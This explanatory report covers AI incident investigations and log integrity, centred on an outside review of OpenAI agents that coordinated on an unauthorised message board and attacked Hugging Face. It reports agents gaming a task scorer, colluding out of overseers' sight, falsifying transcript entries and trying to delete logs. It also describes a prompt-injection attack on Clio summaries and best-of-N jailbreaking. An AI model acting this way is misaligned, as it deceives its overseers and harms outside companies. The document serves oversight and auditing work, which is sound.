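Data can also overlap in a less noticeable way when a team trains its monitor on reviewers' past decisions to reduce false alarms. Since the reviewers have read only flagged transcripts, the training data contain the 4,999 false alarms and the 140 harmful cases, but none of the 60 misses. The new monitor may learn to pass anything that resembles an old false alarm, including harmful transcripts that reviewers had wrongly dismissed. If an evaluator then tests it on the same archive, it will probably seem more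 precise, but the evaluator won't be able to tell from the archive whether it misses more than before. To prevent this, the company could have reviewers label a random sample of unflagged transcripts every week and withhold part of that sample from the team that trains the monitor.

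## What happened when outside investigators worked from records the company had selected?

In August 2026, three outside investigators used a second record to work out how much was missing from the transcripts OpenAI had given them about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's first selection contained only about a quarter of the messages in which agents discussed the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what a group of AI agents at OpenAI did and how the investigators received their evidence. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked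 out how to produce the answers to their hacking tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### How the collection of transcripts grew

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. The team began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. It asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a fuller copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. In the draft it sent OpenAI on 1 August, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing.

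On 3 August, the team proposed collecting a much broader set of data. It also offered to continue with the data it had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because reconstructing the rest would have taken much longer, and invited the team back to ask about the existing data. During that visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

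This is a reasonable way to reconstruct a break-in, but it distorts the answers to other questions. An agent that found the message board, read about the attack and decided not to take part would leave fewer signs of intrusion in its transcript than an attacker would, so the search would be less likely to find the transcript. An investigator who had only the selected transcripts would probably overestimate how readily agents joined in.

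For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July in which one of the two models involved had mentioned the board's location on the server. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier transcripts, and allowing for overlap, the team had about 1,300.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Result of the completeness test |
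|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of intrusion | No test yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs of intrusion | Authors found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack, later 6 of 15, then 25% of about 300 |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Any mention of the board, plus the earlier set | Exact action found for 93 of 100 messages of all kinds |

An advantage of the simpler search is that outsiders can see what it leaves out. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, and the collection excludes those that never came across the board, so the team could not compare agents that used the board with agents that did not. OpenAI, which held all the runs, reports that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. It also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. The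 investigators could have checked the second claim against the board, but not the first.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

The board stored the agents' messages separately from their transcripts. Each message must have come from an agent or a script that an agent had written, so with a complete set of transcripts, the team should be able to pick any message at random and find its source. A message with no source in the transcripts suggests that a transcript, or part of one, is missing.

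On its second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random, excluding the file fragments that agents had also posted. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three to their authors. That is 20%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. The team told OpenAI that the transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the activity related to the attack, which this result only just supports.

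OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15 messages. The team's search had missed half of those writers. Chance in drawing the sample cannot explain the difference, because both searches used the same messages. With six out of 15, the confidence interval runs from 16% to 68%, so the sample no longer showed that most of the activity was missing. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for writers missed in the search.

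OpenAI confirmed the investigators' concern with a larger sample. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these to an author in the set, with an interval of only about 20% to 30%. This search probably missed some authors too, and OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI's original search collected messages discussing the attack about as well as random selection would have. A random 285 of the final 1,300 transcripts would have contained about 22% of those messages on average, close to the share the search found. OpenAI may have been looking for the main steps of the break-in instead, and a search could find those while missing most of the agents that helped.

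The team repeated the test on the final collection with a new sample of 100 messages on any subject. It traced 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them. It linked six more to an agent in the collection without finding the action, usually because that part of the transcript was missing. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost recent activity when the agent's isolated computer reset. The team could not identify the author of the remaining message.

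From this sample, the team concluded that agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second estimate fits the sample well. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%. Either way, the collection was far more complete than the one the team had used ten days earlier.

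Both the final search and the test depend on the board, so if an agent attacked Hugging Face without using it, the search would have missed the agent's transcript and the test would not have revealed the omission. The earlier search for signs of intrusion could have caught some such agents. The team also found agents communicating in other places, including outside services, but its scans suggested that those places carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

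The copy of the board was also filtered. OpenAI had copied about 20 million entries from the server, and the team worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication.

Both records also came from OpenAI. The test works well against careless selection, because someone who omits a transcript by mistake is unlikely to omit the matching messages too, but it would be weaker if a company deliberately removed both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and a company trying to hide transcripts would be unlikely to have volunteered a larger sample showing how many were missing.

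### What the investigators learned from more data

After the second visit, the team had a general picture of what the agents discussed and how they reasoned about breaking the rules, but it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger collection, the team could see which agents had written and read each message, and it used this to put together a history of projects involving dozens or even hundreds of agents.

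The messages on the board were hard to interpret. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They had had the full copy of the board since the end of July, but learned only on their third visit that the word was part of an agent's name. That agent was one of the main organisers and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

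The team discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had falsified some of the records it was reading, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). An earlier scan for deception had missed this, and the team designed a new scan after following up the results. The additional transcripts were therefore only part of the reason for the discovery. The team also had more time and better questions by then, and the effects of the three are difficult to separate.

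More complete data also made it easier to say what had not happened. A scan of the full collection found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person to the misbehaviour, and none that had tried to. The earlier transcripts would have been much weaker evidence for this, because they left out many agents, any of which might have raised the alarm. The scan could still have missed a case.

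Some findings come from earlier work that the investigators did not have time to rerun on the final collection. Their examples of agents evading automated security checks, for instance, come from a scan of the first 285 transcripts. They try to mark such findings in their footnotes.

Raw records can correct a mistaken account even when they are incomplete. Cotra expected to find that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, which Forlini says was also the common description in the press. The agents' reasoning showed instead that most of them wanted information about the scorer. An investigator who received only a list of the files they took might never have learned this.

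### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model had first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those are sensible limits for a study of that attack. Nearly all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later. The period excluded the first message board, in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

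The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what their main actions were, what their reasoning was, whether they had concealed anything, whether they had worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had investigated and responded to the incident. The team therefore had no mandate to judge the decision to let the evaluation continue after the June alert. The team also did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication or check its claims. The two reports agree on much of the story, but METR and Redwood vouch only for their own. Because both reports appeared on the same day, a reader could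 easily assume that one confirms the other.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR's team spoke in some depth with nine researchers and eventually received nearly complete transcripts for one week, but it did not get access to run all the models or search the training data.

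The team could not use the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just broken into another company was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the team from, for example, giving the model the same test with only solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat. The team could establish what the agents did and what reasons they gave at the time. Explaining how training had produced the behaviour was outside the team's remit, so OpenAI's account of that rests on its own analysis.

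### Redactions and incentives

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. To limit the effect of redactions, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This safeguard is useful because the investigators saw the full version and could have changed the statement if OpenAI had refused to let them describe an important redaction.

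Some of the redactions still stop readers from checking the team's reasoning. The team first calculated that computer resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they encountered the board. It then decided that 3% to 4% was more accurate, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. The lower figure is probably about right, because it is consistent with the message test. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

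The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. In at least one case, the team left a passage out because it was too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it. A paraphrase already contains the investigators' interpretation, so readers have a harder time questioning that interpretation without the raw excerpt. This matters most where the text is ambiguous, as the agents' reasoning often was.

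OpenAI also commented on drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. In response, the team made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Companies often have a legitimate reason to comment, since they can spot factual errors that outsiders would miss. Changes in emphasis are harder to assess because readers cannot compare the drafts.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the team valued at roughly $400,000. It was more concerned about future access, since it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

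Few evaluators admit to this kind of pressure so openly. Disclosing it helps readers see where to be careful, though it doesn't remove the pressure. The pressure could easily soften a sentence about OpenAI's conduct, but it is much less likely to have changed how many of the 100 messages had an author in the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also give OpenAI a good deal of credit for inviting them in while its own investigation was still under way, answering their questions, and twice bringing them back to address gaps they had pointed out. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. OpenAI deserves the praise for widening access, since a two-day investigation would have ended with an incomplete set of transcripts and no confident conclusions. But each extension was OpenAI's choice, and if it had declined, the investigators could only have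 described the gap in their report.

### An analyst from the incident

The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many were several million tokens long, and a person would need about 100 hours of steady reading to finish one of 2 million tokens. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

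These analysing agents ran twelve scans over the full collection, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote up the results, which ran to well over 1,000 pages. The investigators checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

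Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team took a while to notice some of these errors and expects that others remain.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analysing agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators warn that the examples in their report may therefore make the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were.

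The team noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but could not rule them out because it was not confident that it would have noticed them. Instances of the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might encourage more of it. In a thread on X archived by The Code, a team member added that they had no strong reason to expect the analysing AIs to sabotage the investigation.

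The risk is greatest for findings that something rarely happened. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on scans that found little, and a biased or careless reader would also find little. The team acknowledges this and says stronger examples could exist, especially if there were only a few.

The team also used GPT-5.6 Terra to sort messages by project, but Terra belongs to the same family as Sol and may share many of its weaknesses. A model from a different developer could have provided a partial check by rereading a random sample of the transcripts, and people could then have examined the cases where it disagreed with Sol. If OpenAI did not want to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, it could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

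### Did the agents corrupt the evidence?

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The team found at least 96 such transcripts and believes the true number is somewhat higher, because its scan missed some cases it already knew about. All the falsified entries it saw were small tests that were easy to spot. It looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledges that skilful falsification would be harder to detect.

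The copy of the message board may also have been altered. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the server to delete or edit messages fairly easily. The team thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent. It saw agents try to delete messages before 14 July, but none succeeded. It had no transcripts from later days, so it could not check what happened then.

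OpenAI seems to contradict the investigators about the transcripts. Its technical report says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and Cotra writes that agents managed to affect the team's own logs in places.

Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one used to produce the investigators' transcripts. OpenAI does not say whether they do. The investigators guessed that a model grading these runs would have read transcripts like theirs, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

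OpenAI may also have used "affected" more narrowly, to mean only that agents altered or deleted existing log entries. If so, the investigators agree with OpenAI, because they saw no agent succeed at that either. But an unaltered log can still contain entries that were false when written. Most readers would take OpenAI's sentence to mean that the logs were accurate, and the investigators' transcripts were not entirely accurate.

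It is less likely that OpenAI didn't know about the false entries. On 19 August, a week before both reports came out, the team sent OpenAI a draft that included the new findings.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the incident, based on a test using records of the same events. How far outsiders can trust that claim depends partly on whether the log its monitors read contains the same false entries as the transcripts. The false entries probably made little difference to the test, because they were few and obvious, and the agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, which the monitor also reads. OpenAI could settle the question by checking the log against a few of the 96 transcripts.

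## Which records are kept, and how can others tell that they are complete?

When OpenAI gave the outside investigators their final set of transcripts in mid-August, the runs were about five weeks old. If they had been ordinary requests from business customers, OpenAI would normally have deleted them by then under its terms. An evaluator therefore needs to know how long a company keeps each kind of record before deciding whether a missing one is suspicious.

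### Customers' conversations

Many business customers reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The table shows how long Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep these requests and the model's answers. The sources are Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, OpenAI's guide to API data, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google's equivalent page for cloud customers.

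| Service | Ordinary requests | Requests that a safety system flags |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores for up to 7 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No log for abuse monitoring | Prompts only, up to 90 days |

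These differences affect what an evaluator can measure. Google keeps all Gemini API requests for 55 days, so an evaluator could read a random sample of the unflagged ones and estimate how many harmful requests its filters miss. Google Cloud's rule leaves no unflagged requests to sample, and it covers only prompts, so the records don't show how the model responded. Three years after Anthropic flags a conversation, an evaluator could still count the flag but could no longer read the conversation to check whether the flag was right.

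Consumer apps, by contrast, keep old chats because people want to return to them. Anthropic lets users delete a conversation and then removes it from storage within 30 days. ChatGPT has the same limit, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), with exceptions for legal and security reasons. An evaluator could therefore study several years of consumer chats, but users would already have deleted some of them, perhaps the ones they least wanted anyone to read.

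Customers may also have their own records. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs for software developers that are separate from the company's abuse-monitoring records. Two separate logs of the same requests would help find gaps in either one, although a project's owner can turn off the developer log at any time.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps no prompts or responses from these customers after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives. Afterwards, an evaluator might learn from usage statistics how many requests a customer made, but not what was in them.

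Some misuse is very hard to detect if prompts and outputs are not kept. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each attempt may look like an odd request unless the monitor can compare it with the others. Anthropic uses this example in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* to justify a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for customers who have zero retention for other models.

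Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this rule with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Anthropic has since announced a similar scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. By November 2026, eligible customers could use the generally available Mythos-class models with zero retention until that scheme was ready, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

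Both schemes protect confidential material, and a bank's own security staff will often be better than an AI company at judging whether an alert about the bank's work is real. But the developer can't calculate its monitor's precision unless customers report which flags were right. To estimate recall, it would also need customers to read some unflagged requests and share what they found.

Another difficulty is that the alert goes to the customer, who may be the one misusing the model. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives. It also reserves the right to keep and read a particular customer's flagged content if this is reasonably necessary to investigate a severe risk, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to honest customers, but a dishonest one could respond by stopping the misuse, and OpenAI would have no earlier conversations to examine.

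### Reasons for deletion and its cost

Companies have good reasons to delete conversations. European data protection law requires them to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Many customers must also control who reads their data. The businesses that advised Anthropic on its new scheme, for example, handle privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports under strict access rules. Deleted data can't leak in a breach, and a court can't order the company to hand it over.

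How much harm a short retention period does depends on how long people take to notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic and Google took between two and about seven months to discover that their models had broken into real companies during evaluations. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through an API without being flagged, Anthropic's 30-day retention period or Google's 55-day one would have ended before anybody looked for the transcript.

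### The New York Times case

Outsiders can find it difficult to stop the routine deletion of records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and the Times and other publishers later sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI had kept many billions of conversations but continued to delete those that users had removed.

In January 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete (Wang, 2025). By her account, OpenAI was reluctant, citing users' wishes and numerous privacy laws, and by May it still had not said whether it would preserve these chats without an order. On 13 May, she ordered it to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, whatever the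 reason for deletion.

OpenAI objected the next day in a letter to the court, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). This was a serious objection, because few of those people had anything to do with the lawsuit. District judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright.

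The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, nor did it cover API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed.

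The publishers also sought older chats. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and eventually received access to 20 million, which OpenAI had processed to remove or mask personal details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample can represent only the chats that OpenAI still had.

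Suppose that users had deleted 5% of all chats, and that 0.5% of the deleted chats reproduced an article, compared with 0.1% of those that remained. The true rate would be 0.12%, but a sample of the remaining chats would give 0.1%, which is a sixth too low. With a sample of 20 million chats, random error would change the estimate by only about 1.4% either way. A larger sample would reduce the random error but not the error caused by the deletions.

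Records can be preserved without being available to everyone who could use them. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the logs it set aside, and only to meet legal obligations, so a safety evaluator could not search them for misuse. That limit is sensible because many of the users had asked OpenAI to delete their chats.

The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit and could not restore the chats OpenAI had already deleted. An AI company could avoid a similar delay in safety investigations by letting its internal auditors suspend deletion of a defined set of records while the board decides whether the auditors need them.

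### Clio

A company can also let analysts study conversations without reading them. Clio, the Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations, dates from 2024 and gives analysts a summary of each large group. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main stages:

- A small AI model describes each chat, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
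- Software groups the chats with similar descriptions and discards any group below a minimum size, such as 50.
- A larger model reads a random sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
- Another model grades the summary's privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

Clio is useful for finding out what people commonly use a model for, but much less useful for finding a new kind of attack that only 30 people have tried, because it would discard a group that small. The rarest conversations are often both the most important for safety and the easiest to trace to somebody, so lowering the minimum group size would help the evaluator but put these people's privacy at greater risk.

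Annamalai and colleagues also found that an attacker can use the minimum group size to expose a user's private information. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 nearly identical chats about a person with those characteristics. Clio discards them unless the victim's chat joins the group and brings it up to 50. Instructions hidden in the attacker's chats then tell the summarising model to reveal the illness.

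The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and the histories it returned were almost always correct. The privacy grader missed major leaks. However, the researchers attacked a local copy of Clio and invented the victims' chats, and fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them. If hidden instructions can make a summary reveal an illness, they could probably also make it describe an attack as harmless homework, and an evaluator who can't read the original chats would have trouble noticing.

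Other researchers have tried to replace Clio's layers of protection with a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) summarises chats under differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1.

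The same guarantee limits what an investigator can learn. If they think there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation took place, a report with ε of 0.1 can raise that estimate to only about 1.1%. This protects privacy well, but it also means the report can't reveal a serious incident that occurred in a single conversation.

In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers used Clio, now called "Anthropic Insights", to study how people use Claude. Anthropic reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an outsider who both plants chats and reads the resulting summaries, a threat the pilot makes more likely. They acknowledge that such an attack on the live system might require inserting millions of conversations. Outside researchers still depend on Anthropic for anything the summaries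 leave out.

### Logging all internal use

The case for keeping complete records is strongest for a company's internal use of its own models. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that staff use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. A model with harmful aims could weaken the software meant to contain it. The post calls for companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. It presents this as a minimum and predicts that companies will soon also need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

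Anthropic and OpenAI have described extensive monitoring of their internal agents. The post assumes that companies can't see all the internal use of their models unless they say they can, which is now too pessimistic about some of the use at these two companies. But the customer terms above do not cover the internal agents' logs, and it isn't publicly clear how long either company keeps them.

A full log is valuable because nobody has to predict which runs will matter. A monitor that reads one session in 500 misses most of what happens, but a better monitor can read the other 499 later if they are still in storage. In August 2026, Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins only because it had kept them.

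Storage is a weak reason not to log everything. A transcript of 2 million tokens takes up roughly 8 megabytes as plain text, so a million of them would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Images and large files would add to this. Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them, but a company can decide later how many to read.

Privacy and security are better objections to keeping a complete log. Employees may ask a model about a medical problem or a dispute with their manager, and lawyers may use one to prepare confidential advice. The log would also attract thieves, and an agent that broke into it could learn a lot about how the company monitors agents.

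These are strong arguments for encrypting the log and limiting who can read it. They also justify deleting some kinds of records early, but not erasing all evidence that they existed. A marker with the run's number, the date and the reason for deletion would reveal very little and would let an evaluator count the missing records.

### Custody, write-once storage and deletion

Evaluators also need to know that nobody has changed the records since the system made them. NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, includes several measures for this besides AC-5, its rule on separation of duties. One of these, AU-9, requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. AU-9 also has enhancements, which add measures for organisations that need stronger protection.

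One improvement is to store the records on a physically separate system from the one they describe. This matters especially for AI agents, because an agent that takes over a server can do anything the server's administrator can, including edit logs. At OpenAI, agents gained enough control of a package server to delete messages from it. If the server had continually sent copies to a machine the agents could not reach, investigators could have compared those copies with what remained on the server.

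Separate custody goes further by giving control of the copies to different people, such as an internal audit team or an outside firm. The copies should leave the monitoring team's systems as soon as possible, because a team that sends them once a week has up to a week to change the records first.

Write-once storage allows new records to be added but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a fixed date. Neither an administrator nor an agent that has stolen the administrator's password can override this. The company can still meet an ordinary deletion deadline by setting the lock to expire on that date. Deleting a record sooner is harder, but the company can encrypt each record with its own key and later destroy a key to make that record unreadable. The people who can destroy keys then need as much supervision as those who could otherwise delete records.

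Another enhancement requires two authorised people to approve the deletion or movement of records. The second person should come from outside the monitoring team, since colleagues who share a manager and a deadline may approve each other's requests without much thought. Both approvers should also see a description of the specific records affected, because someone who sees only "clean up old files" has little reason to refuse.

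NIST's standard set of controls for high-impact government systems includes physically separate storage and cryptographic protection for records. Write-once storage and two-person approval are optional. Another control, AU-5, requires the system to alert staff if logging fails, which is useful because protecting existing records doesn't help if the system never recorded an event.

### A chain of five records

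A hash chain lets outsiders detect changes to a set of records without storing the records. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the system calculates each fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint, so altering one record changes every later fingerprint.

A simple function can show how this works. In this example, each of five records corresponds to a three-digit number. A record's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the record's number and keeping the last three digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its fingerprint is its own number, 104. The second record's number is 215, so its fingerprint is 7 × 104 + 215 = 943.

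| Record | Number | Fingerprint | Number after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job starts | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 2. Agent opens the database | 215 | 943 | 215 | 943 |
| 3. Agent uses another team's password | 377 | 978 | 312 | 913 |
| 4. Agent searches for files | 128 | 974 | 128 | 519 |
| 5. Job finishes | 450 | 268 | 450 | 083 |

On the day of the job, the system sends the last fingerprint, 268, to an outside auditor. Later, somebody changes the third record to show that the agent used its own password. If they leave the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that the third one is wrong. If they recalculate the last three, the chain will look consistent, but it will end in 083, which doesn't match the auditor's 268.

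The auditor would know that a record had changed, but not which one. With a copy of every fingerprint, they could see that the first two still matched and the third did not. They would also notice if the fifth record were deleted, because the chain would end in 974. But the last fingerprint protects only the records made before the auditor received it, so the system should send a new one often.

The function in the example is too weak for real use, because someone could also adjust the fourth record until the chain ended in 268 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same fingerprint. These fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the content, so a company could give them to an outsider without sharing any conversations.

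A company can also delete records without breaking a hash chain if the system calculates a separate fingerprint for each record and builds the chain from those fingerprints. When the company deletes a record, it keeps the fingerprint, so the auditor can still check the rest of the chain. If the deleted record was very short, someone might guess its content and test the guess against the fingerprint. To prevent this, the system can add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the record.

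None of this helps detect an event that the system never captured. Suppose the agent also copied the files to an outside server between the fourth and fifth records, using a machine that the logging system did not cover. The chain would contain the same five records and end in 268, and every check would succeed. A chain will also preserve an entry that was false when the system recorded it, such as those that agents wrote into some of OpenAI's transcripts.

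### Comparing runs with transcripts

An evaluator needs to compare the logs with a second source to find events that the logging system never recorded. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. They might compare a company's list of payments with the bank's and look for the reason for each difference.

An AI company could begin by comparing its transcripts with the list of runs in its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. If the scheduler lists 10,000 runs for one week and the company has 9,640 transcripts, the other 360 runs need an explanation. The evaluator should match runs to transcripts by identification number, because a duplicate transcript could otherwise hide a missing one.

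Suppose the company investigates and finds the following:

| Explanation | Runs | Could the model have misbehaved? |
|---|---|---|
| The job failed before the model received any input | 210 | No |
| The machine had logging turned off | 90 | Yes |
| Someone deleted the transcript under a retention rule | 40 | Yes |
| No explanation | 20 | Yes |

The company can now account for 340 of the 360 missing transcripts. Of those, 210 were from failed jobs and can be ruled out, but the other 130 runs, and the 20 still unexplained, could have involved misbehaviour. If 10 of the 9,640 surviving transcripts show harmful behaviour, the rate among all 10,000 runs could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. Ruling out the failed jobs lowers the upper limit to 1.6%. An evaluator who assumed that the missing runs were like the others would report about 0.1%, which could be too low by a factor of 16.

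It is risky to assume that missing records have an innocent explanation, because misbehaviour can itself cause records to disappear. An agent might crash its machine, fill the disk or turn off the logging software. The evaluator should therefore ask for evidence for each explanation of a missing record, such as an error report for a failed job or the two approvals for a deletion.

The scheduler's list may be incomplete too. Anthropic's logging missed one employee's agents, and a job started by hand may never appear in a scheduler. Bills for computing time, or the processors' own usage counters, could reveal such jobs. Ideally a different team would run each of these systems, so that one team's mistake wouldn't affect both sides of the comparison.

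To find transcripts that end too early, the evaluator could compare the number of tokens in each transcript with the number the model produced, according to the system that runs it. Matching runs to transcripts will not reveal this problem. A company would need to do both checks before its routine deletions, because afterwards it can't tell the transcripts it deleted from those it never had, unless it has kept markers for the deletions.

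### What companies are known to do

Anthropic says that each time staff read a customer's retained conversation with its Mythos-class models, it records the access in a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. It does not explain how the log works. The log protects customers from curious employees, and an auditor could use it to see who has read which conversations, but not to check whether the conversations themselves are complete or unaltered.

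Anthropic and OpenAI are introducing ways for business customers to hold their own records, which is a form of separate custody. Google already stores logs for one restricted version of its Gemini 4 Argon model inside the customer's environment, for up to 30 days. These arrangements mainly protect confidentiality. They could also help an investigator, because the AI company would find it hard to change a customer's copy, but only if the customer agreed to share it. They do not cover the companies' own agents, evaluations or training runs.

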